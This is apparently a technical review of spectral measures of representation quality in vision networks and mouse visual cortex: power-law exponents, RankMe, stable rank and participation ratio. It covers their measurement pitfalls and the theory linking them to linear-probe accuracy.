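The variance of each response is proportional to n^(−α), so the spectrum is a power law. Differentiating with respect to θ multiplies each response by n. The squared rate at which the whole population's activity changes with the angle is therefore

S = Σ n² · n^(−α) = Σ n^(2−α).

With infinitely many neurons, this sum is finite only if α is greater than 3. For smaller α the activity traces a fractal curve, and almost identical angles can produce clearly different responses.

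The same reasoning works for images that vary in D independent ways. The number of wave patterns with a frequency up to n grows as n^D, so the i-th component has a frequency of roughly i^(1/D) and adds i^(2/D) · i^(−α) to the sum. The sum is finite only if

α > 1 + 2/D.

With D = 1 this gives 3 again. Natural images vary in so many ways that the limit is practically 1, and the measured exponent was practically 1 too. Stringer and colleagues concluded that the cortex spreads its activity over as many directions as smoothness allows.

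Tatsukawa and Teramae confirm that the limit is special but dispute the reason. They computed the Fisher information, which determines how precisely a decoder can recover the angle from the activity. If σ₀² is the variance of the noise in each neuron and σ₁² that of the noise in the angle itself, the Fisher information is

I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁²S).

As S grows without bound, I approaches its maximum of 1/σ₁². A code that is not smooth therefore loses no precision, because a decoder can rely on the intact low-frequency components. The best exponent matched the limit only after Tatsukawa and Teramae subtracted a penalty for the energy the activity uses.

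The smoothness argument is weaker still for artificial networks. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power Laws in Deep Representation Learning*, the forerunner of α-ReQ, quote a related result from Stringer and colleagues: if the total variance is finite and the similarity between inputs is a continuous function, the eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/i. They add that this loses its force when the number of features is finite, because the eigenvalues then have a finite sum for any α. (Agrawal and colleagues also had a reason from regression theory to favour values near 1.)

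### Later measurements in brains

Pospisil and Pillow (2024) cast doubt on the mouse result in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showing that the method of Stringer and colleagues is biased. Noise tilts the estimated axes away from the directions in which the image-driven activity varies most, so the method underestimates the leading eigenvalues and makes the spectrum look too flat. In simulations with a known exponent, the method consistently underestimated it.

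Pospisil and Pillow instead made unbiased estimates of the averages of the eigenvalues' first, second and higher powers, then looked for a spectrum that matched them. No single power law matched for the seven original recordings, but a broken power law did, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest. The original method had given an average exponent of 1.01 on the same data, which describes neither part. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

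The bend also affects how many dimensions the activity seems to have. Compared with a power law of exponent 1, the participation ratio was 1.68 times higher, yet 357 directions rather than 902 covered 75% of the variance. The participation ratio is higher because it depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, and the first ten are unusually even. Fewer directions are needed because that count depends more on the tail, which is steep.

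Evidence from primates is mixed. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found an exponent near 1 in macaque primary visual cortex, but they had only 166 neurons and asked for larger recordings. In humans, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner) presented power-law spectra as universal. *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) found exceptions in brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of natural scenes over a year. A power law with an exponent near 1 fitted the eigenvalues reasonably well in most visual areas, but it fitted poorly in the presubiculum, the prostriate area and four areas of the temporal lobe. Effective rank rose towards the higher areas, so these exceptions were not cases of collapse.

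To look for a parallel in an artificial network, the same group trained one with Barlow Twins on 100 ImageNet classes. Its representations followed a power law closely throughout training. Fine-tuning it with labels raised accuracy by at least five percentage points over a linear probe, but the power law no longer fitted well. They attribute the poorer fit to training for one task, which keeps the variation the task needs and suppresses the rest, so the spectrum drops sharply at some point. If so, a poor fit can indicate specialisation rather than bad features.

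### From features to a slope

The procedure for a network is short:

1. Run a set of images through the frozen encoder and collect the features from one layer.
2. Compute their covariance matrix. Agrawal and colleagues assume centred features, although the pseudocode of Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues leaves out the step that subtracts the mean.
3. Compute the eigenvalues and sort them from largest to smallest.
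4. Take the logarithm of each eigenvalue and of its rank i. A power law becomes ln λᵢ = ln c − α ln i, a straight line with slope −α.
5. Choose which ranks to include.
6. Fit a line to these points by least squares and reverse the sign of its slope.

The fitted exponent for the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 from the previous section is 1.40. Leaving out the largest eigenvalue raises it to 1.63. A change this large is unsurprising with five points, but the choice of which ranks to fit also matters for spectra with thousands of eigenvalues.

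Agrawal and colleagues prove theorems that require the eigenvalues to follow a power law only from some rank onwards, which partly justifies skipping the first few when fitting. They call a code with a small α dense and one with a large α sparse.

### What an exponent implies for stable rank

If the power law is exact, α and the feature dimension d determine every rank measure. The largest eigenvalue is c, so dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by it gives

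stable rank = 1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … + d^(−α).

The table shows this sum for three feature dimensions, with RankMe for comparison.

| α | Stable rank, d = 512 | Stable rank, d = 2,048 | Stable rank, d = 8,192 | RankMe, d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 89 | 180 | 1,961 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 1,587 |
| 1.5 | 2.52 | 2.57 | 2.59 | 882 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 281 |

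With 2,048 features, the largest eigenvalue holds about 1% of the variance at α = 0.5, 12% at α = 1 and 61% at α = 2. As α increases, RankMe falls much more slowly than the stable rank because it uses singular values, which decay with half the exponent of the eigenvalues. At α = 1, the value that α-ReQ favours, RankMe is at 77% of its maximum while the stable rank is at 0.4%.

The effect of d depends on whether the sum keeps growing as one adds terms. For α below 1, it grows roughly as d^(1−α)/(1−α), so at α = 0.5 four times as many features double the stable rank. At α = 1, it grows like the natural logarithm of d, and each doubling of d adds about 0.69. For α above 1, the sum converges to a limit. At α = 2 the limit is 1.645 and the first 20 terms already add up to 1.60, so thousands more features make almost no difference. Convergence is slow when α is just above 1. At α = 1.1 the limit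 is 10.6, but with 2,048 features the stable rank has reached only 5.9.

If α is small, two networks of different widths can have the same α but very different stable ranks. Comparing them by α avoids this dependence on width, but only if both spectra follow a power law.

### How the fit depends on the range

Studies fit the power law over different ranges of ranks, none with a strong justification. Stringer and colleagues used ranks 11 to 500. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues used ranks 10 to about 100 and gave higher ranks somewhat less weight. Arputharaj and colleagues used ranks 10 to 0.9d. Pospisil and Pillow point out that it is unclear how to choose the range in advance when the true exponent is unknown.

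Two fits that both start at rank 10 can still differ if they end at different ranks. With d = 2,048 features, the range from rank 10 to 0.9d contains 1,834 eigenvalues, and 95% of them lie beyond rank 100. Those eigenvalues largely determine the slope unless the fit gives them less weight, whereas a fit that stops at rank 100 excludes them.

To test how much the fitting range matters, Arputharaj and colleagues computed α for 260 vision models over five ranges and correlated it with accuracy on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs. With ranks 10 to 0.9d, the rank correlation was 0.32. When the range ended at d/2, it was −0.29, so a larger α was associated with lower accuracy instead of higher. On ImageNet, the correlation stayed between −0.12 and −0.14 for all five ranges.

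They attribute the reversal to the largest eigenvalues, but their results leave this uncertain. They write that the range ending at d/2 included these eigenvalues, while their table lists it as starting at rank 10. Two other ranges, ending at 0.8d and d, did include them, and the correlations there were only −0.14 and −0.03. If the table is right, cutting off more of the tail was enough to reverse the sign.

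### Spectra that only look like power laws

Power laws have "been found almost everywhere people look", as Jakob Macke put it in Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019). The usual check on a fit is r², the share of the variation in the logarithms of the eigenvalues that the fitted line explains. This check makes power laws easy to find because the eigenvalues are in decreasing order, so the points always slope downwards and a line explains much of their variation whatever the true shape.

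The eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 mostly halve from one to the next, which is exponential decay, not a power law, yet a power-law fit gives an r² of 0.97. An ordinary fit over ranks 10 to 100 gives an r² above 0.9 whenever each eigenvalue is a fixed fraction of the one before it. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues accepted a brain area as following a power law if r² exceeded 0.6. A spectrum must be far from a straight line to miss that threshold, so their rejections are more convincing than their acceptances.

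Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009) is often cited on the problems of fitting power laws. Arputharaj and colleagues cite it for the objection that a line fitted on logarithmic axes is sensitive to the range used for the fit. This matters most when the spectrum bends, because each range then gives a different exponent and none describes the whole spectrum.

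Suppose that 2,048 eigenvalues follow the pattern that Pospisil and Pillow found in mice, with an exponent of 0.5 up to the tenth eigenvalue and 1.2 after it. A line fitted from rank 10 onwards matches those eigenvalues exactly and gives α = 1.2. A power law with that exponent throughout would have a stable rank of 4.5, but this spectrum has a stable rank of 15.2. The fit is misleading about the directions with the most variance because it leaves them out.

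Collapsed embeddings cause a different problem. Garrido and colleagues plotted the singular values of several networks and found that a power law described those without collapse well. In a collapsed network, the singular values form a plateau and then drop, and the fitted line matched even the plateau poorly. This matters for α-ReQ because Agrawal and colleagues treat a large α as the mark of dimensional collapse, but a collapsed spectrum may have no meaningful exponent. Garrido and colleagues also saw no tendency for accuracy to rise as α approached 1.

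### Negative exponents

Arputharaj and colleagues compared the measures on artificial power-law spectra with α from −2 to 2, each sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. When α is negative, the formula produces rising eigenvalues, so sorting reverses their order. On logarithmic axes, the sorted curve stays nearly flat over most ranks and drops steeply at the end. At α = −1, for example, the eigenvalues are proportional to d, d − 1, d − 2 and so on down to 1.

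RankMe and NESum (the stable rank of centred features) both peak at α = 0, but NESum is far more sensitive to changes in α near 0. With 2,048 features, raising α from 0 to 0.1 cuts NESum by 48% and RankMe by about 0.1%.

NESum and RankMe fall more slowly as α drops below 0 than as it rises above 0. At α = −1 the eigenvalues add up to d(d + 1)/2 and the largest is d, so NESum is (d + 1)/2, or 1,024.5 for 2,048 features. At α = 1 it is 8.2. RankMe is about 1,905 at α = −1 and 1,587 at α = 1. The condition number is √d, or about 45, in both cases because it depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. At α = −1, NESum divided by d is about 0.5 for any width, which explains why the normalised measures hardly change with d when α is negative.

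Negative exponents matter because many real spectra look like these sorted curves. Arputharaj and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of trained models with 1,000 to 1,024 features and found the same long, nearly flat stretch followed by a sharp decline.

α-ReQ would assign such a spectrum a positive exponent, since any decreasing curve has a downward slope. For the sorted curve with α = −1 and 2,048 features, a line through all the ranks gives an exponent of about 0.65. A true power law with that exponent has a stable rank of about 39, against the actual 1,024.5. The r² of this fit is only 0.42, so the mismatch is easy to spot, but not in a study that reports α alone.

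## Measurement choices that change the result

Before computing a spectral measure, researchers have to choose a layer, a set of images, preprocessing and a sample size. Each choice changes the eigenvalues, sometimes enough to reduce the stable rank from 1,000 to 2.

### Embedding or representation

Garrido and colleagues defined RankMe on embeddings because they found that they had to measure the embedding even to predict how well the representation performs. If RankMe is computed on the representation instead, the direction of the change depends on the training method. With SimCLR the value tends to rise, because much of the collapse happens in the projector. With VICReg it may fall, because the loss flattens the embedding's spectrum but acts only indirectly on the representation.

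Public releases usually omit the projector, so people who download a model can rarely compute RankMe on the projector's output. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore computed it on the encoder's output. The example code of Reptrix, a software library for these measures, does the same. The results are not comparable with Garrido's, although both are called RankMe.

It is also unclear whether to measure the representation or the embedding. LiDAR, a version of effective rank by Thilak and colleagues, discounts variation among views of the same image. In their tests on VICReg, it predicted accuracy best when computed on the representation and far worse when computed on the embedding, whereas Garrido recommends the embedding for RankMe.

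Some networks have no obvious embedding to measure. DINO's projector ends in a clustering layer, so Garrido and colleagues measured the output just before that layer. I-JEPA replaces the projector with a network that predicts hidden blocks of the image, so Thilak and colleagues computed ordinary RankMe on the encoder's output.

The projector's output (the embedding) can have more dimensions than the encoder's output (the representation). When Garrido and colleagues put a projector with 8,192 outputs on an encoder with 2,048, some RankMe values exceeded 2,048. This is possible because a non-linear projector can map the representations onto a curved surface that spans more than 2,048 dimensions. Garrido and colleagues counted such values as 2,048, since the curvature adds no degrees of freedom.

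The phrase "the encoder's output" can be ambiguous. The public Barlow Twins network has an extra final layer, which the Reptrix example removes to get 2,048 features. Arputharaj and colleagues seem to have kept that layer. They list the network with 1,000 features and 25.6 million parameters, and VICReg's ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 23.5 million parameters. The difference of about 2 million parameters is the size of a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs. If they did keep it, the rank they measured for Barlow Twins could not exceed 1,000.

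### Pooling and input images

A vision transformer produces one vector for each image patch and often a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. Arputharaj and colleagues used the class token for transformers and the average over positions for convolutional networks, but did not test how much this choice matters. In principle, averaging reduces variation that differs from patch to patch. If that variation is independent across 196 patches, its variance falls by a factor of 196, while variation shared by all patches is unchanged. Averaging therefore lowers the rank measures if the variance in the directions with small eigenvalues comes from this local variation.

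The choice of images can also change the result. Garrido and colleagues found that RankMe fell by around 50% when they switched from ImageNet to other data sets, while the thresholded rank hardly changed. They suggest that some features are less common in the new images, which shrinks their singular values without making them zero. The order of the networks stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.99 between the values on ImageNet and on the other data sets.

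Using augmented views adds the variation within each image to the variation between images, which can raise or lower the measures. If it adds 1 to each of the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank rises from 2.00 to 2.33. If it adds 8 to the largest eigenvalue only, the stable rank falls to 1.50.

Thilak and colleagues recommend computing RankMe on inputs altered in the same way as in training. For I-JEPA, Kendall's τ between RankMe and probe accuracy was 0.58 when they used the encoder's output for 10,000 clean images, and 0.75 when they used the embeddings of 1,000 images with 50 masks each. When they used the target network's embeddings instead, τ was 0.57. The choice of which output to measure may therefore explain as much of the gain as the masks do.

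### Centring

Without centring, the matrix in place of the covariance matrix C is

(1/N) ZᵀZ = C + mmᵀ,

where m is the average feature vector. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) describes the difference as a rank-one update: the mean contributes a single direction, with a weight equal to its squared length.

Suppose that 1,000 uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1. Every measure should give 1,000. An unsubtracted mean raises one eigenvalue from 1 to 1 + ‖m‖² and leaves the other 999 alone:

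| Squared length of the mean | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 108 | 720 | 986 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 63 | 927 |
| 9,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 737 |

The third row is realistic for a standard ResNet, whose representation consists of averages of non-negative activations and so has a mean well above zero. If each feature's mean equals its standard deviation, the squared length of m equals the total variance, as in that row. RankMe is affected least, which is fortunate because, according to *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), its released code does not centre the features.

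In a collapsed network, skipping centring has the opposite effect and makes the collapse look milder. If the features vary only along one line, with variance 1, and their mean is perpendicular to that line and has length 1, the uncentred eigenvalues are 1 and 1. Every measure then gives 2 instead of 1.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives another reason to centre. In its experiment on captioned photographs, centring and rescaling made the features of every pair of models more similar, so part of the mean seems to reflect the model rather than the images. Centring here means subtracting each feature's average over the images. Subtracting each image's average over the features generally gives a different dimensionality, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025).

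### Scaling vectors and coordinates

Scaling each feature vector to length 1 stops a few long vectors from dominating the spectrum. Suppose that 99% of images have features spread evenly over 100 directions, and that the remaining 1% have vectors ten times as long that all point the same way. The stable rank is about 2 before scaling and about 50 after. Scaling also discards any information in the lengths, and it does not remove the mean. Centred vectors no longer have a mean of exactly zero after scaling.

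For outlier coordinates, the remedy is instead to divide every coordinate by its standard deviation. In the earlier example of 100 ordinary coordinates and one with ten times their standard deviation, this raises the stable rank from 2 to 101. *LAYERSCOPE* reports an effective rank computed on features standardised this way, alongside RankMe on the raw features.

However, standardising gives a coordinate that contains only rounding noise the same weight as any other, so 50 such coordinates can add 50 directions. The result also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the features changes which coordinates have large standard deviations, even though it leaves the eigenvalues of C unchanged.

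### Number of images

A set of N centred vectors with d features has a rank of at most N − 1 or d, whichever is smaller. *SPACE* (2026) shows that the spectral entropy is therefore at most the logarithm of that number. *RiSE* (2026), a paper on detecting forged images, compares the effective ranks of several networks using 100 images per data set, so the sample size limits every value to at most 99.

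Sampling noise distorts the spectrum even when N is well above d. Suppose the features are perfectly white, with a true variance of 1 in every direction. In a finite sample, some directions happen to vary more than others, and the eigenvalues sort them from largest to smallest. For large samples of independent features, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that the eigenvalues spread over the range

(1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², with γ = d/N,

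when N is at least d. With 2,048 features and 25,600 images, the numbers Garrido and colleagues use, γ is 0.08 and the range is 0.51 to 1.65. The largest eigenvalue is thus more than three times the smallest, although the true eigenvalues are all equal. The next table shows the effect on each measure for white features in 2,048 dimensions.

| Images | Eigenvalue range | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | RankMe |
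|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0 to 4 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,242 | 1,649 |
| 25,600 | 0.51 to 1.65 | 1,244 | 1,896 | 1,968 | 2,027 |
| No limit | 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Using too few images therefore lowers all four measures. The stable rank falls most, by 39% at 25,600 images, while RankMe falls by only 1%.

Real spectra are not flat, so the drop in measured rank from using fewer images differs between networks. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final RankMe for 2,048-dimensional embeddings. Thilak and colleagues got over 99% with 10,000 images for I-JEPA's 768 dimensions. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 25,600 images changed the rank correlations with accuracy by about 0.002 at most.

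Tsitsulin and colleagues computed these measures for several supervised networks on subsamples of the ImageNet training set and compared them with the values on the full set. RankMe and stable rank needed 8,192 images to come within 10% of the full value, while α-ReQ and the condition number needed 32,768. RankMe and stable rank came within 5% with 16,384 images, but α-ReQ was still more than 5% off with 65,536. A sample large enough for RankMe may therefore be too small for a fitted exponent such as α-ReQ.

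If all the networks have the same width and similar spectra, the bias from using a finite sample may hardly affect their ranking. It matters more when widths differ. With 10,000 images, the estimated participation ratio of white features is 93% of its true value in 768 dimensions, but only 71% in 4,096.

### Correcting the sample-size bias

Chun and colleagues showed how to remove most of this bias from the participation ratio. In terms of the Gram matrix, the participation ratio is the square of the average squared length of the vectors, divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of images. Those pairs include each image paired with itself. For white features in d dimensions, the squared dot product averages d for two different images but about d² for an image and itself. One pair in N is a self-pair, so the measured value is about

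d² / (d + d²/N) = 1 / (1/d + 1/N).

Leaving out the self-pairs gives d²/d = d, which is correct. Chun and colleagues' estimator also averages only over terms in which no image appears twice by accident, and it treats the corrections for centring the same way. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

In neuroscience the recorded neurons are also a sample, so the same problem arises for columns. With P images and Q neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

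1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true.

If the true dimensionality is 50, measuring it with 200 images and 100 neurons would give about 29. In simulations with the same true value, the corrected estimator stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. In an artificial network, every feature can be measured, so only the correction for the number of images matters.

They confirmed this on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 features per layer, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was much too low at every layer. It still broadly rose towards the middle layers and fell after them, but it didn't show finer differences that appeared in the corrected version. The correction takes about as much computation as the ordinary estimate, but it doesn't apply to RankMe or the stable rank.

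### Feature dimension

No rank measure can exceed the representation's dimension d, so wider networks can score higher. A flat spectrum scores 384 in a small vision transformer and 2,048 in a ResNet-50. Dividing by d removes this difference and gives the share of available directions in use.

Dividing effective rank by the number of features gives a wider network a lower score even when it has the same number of useful directions. Two encoders that each spread their variance evenly over 500 directions both have an effective rank of 500, but if one has 768 features and the other 2,048, their normalised values are 0.65 and 0.24. Similarly, if a network outputs every feature twice, the copies add no information and leave the effective rank unchanged, but they halve the normalised value. This penalty is useful for finding wasted capacity but may not be for predicting accuracy.

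Dividing by d also does not correct for small samples or for steadily decaying spectra, whose normalised values fall as width increases. *LAYERSCOPE* divides its standardised effective rank by the smaller of d and N − 1 for display, so that the highest possible value is 1 even with few samples. This corrects the maximum but not the sampling noise in values below it. The choice of divisor matters because normalising can even reverse the sign of a measure's correlation with accuracy.

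### What a paper needs to report

To make a value reproducible, a paper should state:

- the network checkpoint, the exact layer, whether it comes before or after the projector, and the pooling;
- the data set and split, the number of images, and whether they were clean or altered, with the number of views per image;
- any centring, scaling to unit length or standardising of coordinates, in the order applied;
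- the full formula, including whether it uses singular values or eigenvalues, and the fitted range for α;
- the feature dimension and the raw value alongside any normalised one.

Publishing the eigenvalues along with the chosen measure would let readers compute every other spectral measure for the same features. For a ResNet-50, the list has 2,048 numbers.

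## Why a spectrum might predict accuracy, and why it cannot settle it

Even a carefully measured spectrum contains no information about labels, so any argument that it predicts probe accuracy must also assume something about the tasks people will use the features for or about how the probe learns. RankMe and α-ReQ both include theorems, but these have different assumptions and imply that different spectra are better.

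### RankMe: rank limits what a linear probe can fit

Garrido and colleagues start from regression. Let Y be the matrix of targets, with a row for each image and a column for each of C outputs. In classification, a row has a 1 in the column of the image's class and 0 elsewhere. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, every matrix P of rank R satisfies

‖Y − P‖² ≥ σ²_{R+1}(Y) + … + σ²_C(Y),

where the left side is the sum of the squared entries and the σ's are the singular values of Y in decreasing order.

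A linear probe predicts P = ZW + 1bᵀ, where W contains the weights and b a constant for each output. Multiplying Z by W cannot raise its rank, and the constants add at most 1. Features of low rank therefore leave part of the targets unexplained, whatever the weights. (The final bound in the RankMe paper omits the extra 1, which hardly matters for ranks in the hundreds.)

With 1,000 classes of equal size, for example, all the singular values of Y are equal. Features of rank 100 give predictions of rank 101 at most, so at least 89.9% of the squared total remains as error. This bound falls to zero once the rank reaches the number of classes. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the maximum training accuracy increases with rank, but levels off in classification when the rank passes the number of classes. That happens at ten directions for CIFAR-10, but 2,048 features are too few to reach that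 point for iNaturalist 2018, a set of plant and animal photographs with 8,142 classes.

They also cite a 1965 theorem by Cover. If each of N points gets one of two labels at random, the chance that a flat boundary separates the two classes rises with the number of dimensions and falls with N. For ten points in general position and a boundary through the origin, the chance is 2% in two dimensions, 50% in five and 98% in eight.

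Neither theorem has much bearing on accuracy on real labels. Cover's theorem concerns random labels, and for a million images in 2,048 dimensions the chance of separating those is practically zero at any rank. The Eckart–Young bound concerns squared error, whereas a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. Suppose 1,000 tight clusters, one for each class, are evenly spaced around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a linear classifier can be perfect with features of rank 2. But neighbouring clusters would be only 0.006 radii apart, so a little noise would mix them up. This sensitivity to noise is a good reason to want more directions, but it plays no part in either theorem.

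The bound is also a best case, which features reach only if they vary along directions relevant to the targets. Features with 500 irrelevant directions may fit the targets worse than features with ten relevant ones. Garrido and colleagues therefore limit the comparison to networks trained with the same method.

### From training fit to test accuracy

The theorems are about fitting training labels from embeddings. Users want test accuracy from representations, often on other data sets. To get from one to the other, Garrido and colleagues make three assumptions, which they checked on their own networks:

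- Linear probes do not overfit, so better training accuracy means better test accuracy. The two were highly correlated across data sets.
- Networks with better embeddings also have better representations. Accuracy on one rose almost monotonically with accuracy on the other.
- Networks with higher-rank embeddings on the training images also have higher-rank embeddings on new images. This relation was very close, but looser for StanfordCars, a set of car photographs that overlaps little with ImageNet.

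The assumption about overfitting is the most likely to fail when labels are scarce. A probe with 2,048 features can usually fit any labelling of 2,000 images exactly, so its training accuracy is uninformative.

A larger gap remains, because the theorems concern exact rank and RankMe is a smooth stand-in for it. Features from real networks nearly always have full rank, so the theorems give the same bound for networks whose RankMe values differ widely. Moreover, RankMe responds to changes that make no difference to the bound. For any invertible matrix A,

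ZW = (ZA)(A⁻¹W),

so a probe on the features ZA can make exactly the same predictions as a probe on Z. If A shrinks every direction except one, RankMe falls towards 1 although nothing has become impossible to fit.

RankMe must therefore explain why low-variance directions are hard for a probe to use even when they are present. Garrido and colleagues mention one reason, that probes are easier to optimise on whitened features. α-ReQ has a theorem about this.

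### α-ReQ: the cost of steep and flat spectra

Agrawal and colleagues analyse linear regression by gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. With step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights along direction i by

1 − ηλᵢ.

The step size must stay below 2/λ₁, or the error along the first direction grows. Direction i therefore needs a number of steps proportional to λ₁/λᵢ, which is i^α for a power law. With N training examples and at least as many features, the slowest direction is the Nth, so fitting all N directions takes on the order of N^α steps, and training is slower when α is larger. For 1,000 examples, this is about 32 steps at α = 0.5, 1,000 at α = 1 and a million at α = 2, up to a constant factor.

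Their other theorem counts against a small α. It gives an upper bound on test error that is proportional to the share of variance from some cut-off d̂ onwards:

(d̂^(−α) + … + m^(−α)) / (1 + 2^(−α) + … + m^(−α)),

where m is the rank of the covariance matrix. If m is 2,048 and the cut-off is 100, this share is 95% at α = 0, 37% at α = 1 and 0.6% at α = 2. They conclude that good representations have an α in a "Goldilocks" zone, neither too large nor too small.

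Neither theorem implies that the zone is at α = 1. The training time matters only to someone who uses gradient descent and runs it to convergence. Solving the regression equations directly takes the same number of operations for any α, and stopping early adds little error if the target doesn't depend on the slow directions. A looser upper bound on the test error doesn't mean that the error itself is larger. The bound is also hard to reconcile with RankMe, which favors a higher effective rank. Agrawal and colleagues describe the variance share as a measure of effective rank, but a higher share makes the bound looser.

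### Benign overfitting and the exponent 1

Apart from the mouse recordings, the case for an exponent of exactly 1 comes from *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* by Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019). They consider regression with noisy labels and more features than examples, where many weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly, noise included. Of these, they study the one with the smallest Euclidean length, the minimum-norm solution. Overfitting is benign if this solution's test error still approaches the best possible value as the number of examples n grows.

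That can happen if the noise spreads thinly over many faint directions, where it hardly affects predictions. To measure how much room there is, Bartlett and colleagues drop the first k eigenvalues and compute two ranks from the remainder:

r_k = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

With k = 0 these are the stable rank and the participation ratio. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k reaches a fixed multiple of n. As long as k* is well below n, the noise adds an error of order

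σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The first term is the price of estimating the k* leading directions. The second comes from the faint directions and is small if there are many more of them than examples. In addition, r₀ must be small compared with n, so that the solution does not distort the signal.

For a power law with α above 1, the eigenvalues after the k-th add up to about k^(1−α)/(α−1), which makes r_k about k/(α−1). To reach a multiple of n, k* has to grow in proportion to n, so k*/n never vanishes. For α below 1, the eigenvalues of an infinite-dimensional spectrum have an infinite sum. Only the boundary between these cases is left. For eigenvalues of the form

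λ_k = k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1),

Bartlett and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign if and only if α = 1 and β > 1.

This only weakly supports judging a network by how close its fitted exponent is to 1. A pure 1/i spectrum has β = 0 and fails the condition. A spectrum with α = 1 and β = 2 satisfies it, but its slope on logarithmic axes is about −1.8 at rank 10 and −1.4 at rank 100, so a power-law fit over those ranks would give an exponent well above 1.

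The restriction to α = 1 also disappears in finite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that the eigenvalues can even decay exponentially if one adds a small constant to all of them. For this result to hold, the number of dimensions must grow faster than n, and the added variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that finite dimensions allow a wide range of spectra, including power laws with α above 1.

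Even in infinite dimensions, the critical exponent depends on how we measure the weight vector's length. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) replaces the squares in the Euclidean length with q-th powers. For q between 1 and 2, its sufficient conditions have a critical exponent of 2(q − 1)/q, which is 1 for the Euclidean case (q = 2) and 2/3 for q = 1.5.

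The more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the probe fits its training labels perfectly, and most probes don't. A linear probe on ImageNet has over a million examples and only a few thousand features, so it cannot fit them all. Someone who expects noisy labels can also penalize the weights or stop training early, and then doesn't need low-variance directions to absorb the noise. The theorem also determines only whether the error for one spectrum eventually reaches the optimum, not which of two spectra gives lower error at a given number of labels.

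Agrawal and colleagues simulated regression with finitely many features, power-law spectra and noisy labels, and found the lowest test error near α = 1. But the runs with α above 1 also had high training error, so they had not reached the perfect fit that the theorem assumes. Slow gradient descent explains this pattern better than benign overfitting.

### Adding the target

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for test error that depends on the target. The formula applies to kernel ridge regression, which fits a function by least squares with a penalty on its complexity. A linear probe trained with squared error and a penalty on its weights is the special case in which the kernel is the dot product.

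The formula splits the target into components along the eigenvectors. Without noise, and apart from a factor common to all directions, the share of a component that remains unlearned is

(r / (r + λ))²,

where λ is the eigenvalue of its direction and r is the effective ridge. The effective ridge combines the explicit penalty with a contribution from the spectrum, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. The probe learns directions with eigenvalues well above r and mostly misses those well below it.

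Suppose there are two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and r is 0.1. If the target lies entirely on the first direction, the unlearned share is (0.1/1.1)², or 0.8%. If it lies entirely on the second, the share is (0.1/0.11)², or 83%. The features, the spectrum and every rank measure are the same in both cases, but the errors differ by a factor of 100. To reduce the second error to 0.8%, r would have to fall to 0.001, which takes roughly 100 times as many examples.

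For a target spread over many directions, Canatar and colleagues define task-model alignment, C(ρ), as the share of the target's variance in the first ρ directions. If one target has a higher C(ρ) than another at every ρ, its error is a smaller fraction of its total variance for any number of examples. The eigenvalues, C(ρ) and the noise level together determine this fraction.

They tested the theory on handwritten digits, using a kernel that corresponds to a very wide two-layer network. The two tasks were telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s, where more of the target lay in the leading directions. In another test, a Gaussian kernel had similar eigenvalues on the digits and on CIFAR-10, but very different alignment and learning curves. The formula matched the measured errors closely in both tests. Because the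 images differed along with the labels, these tests don't isolate the target's effect, but one could hardly have predicted from the eigenvalues alone which task was harder.

The part of the error caused by label noise does depend on the spectrum alone, once the effective ridge is known. It equals σ²γ/(1 − γ), with

γ = (1/n) Σ (λᵢ / (r + λᵢ))².

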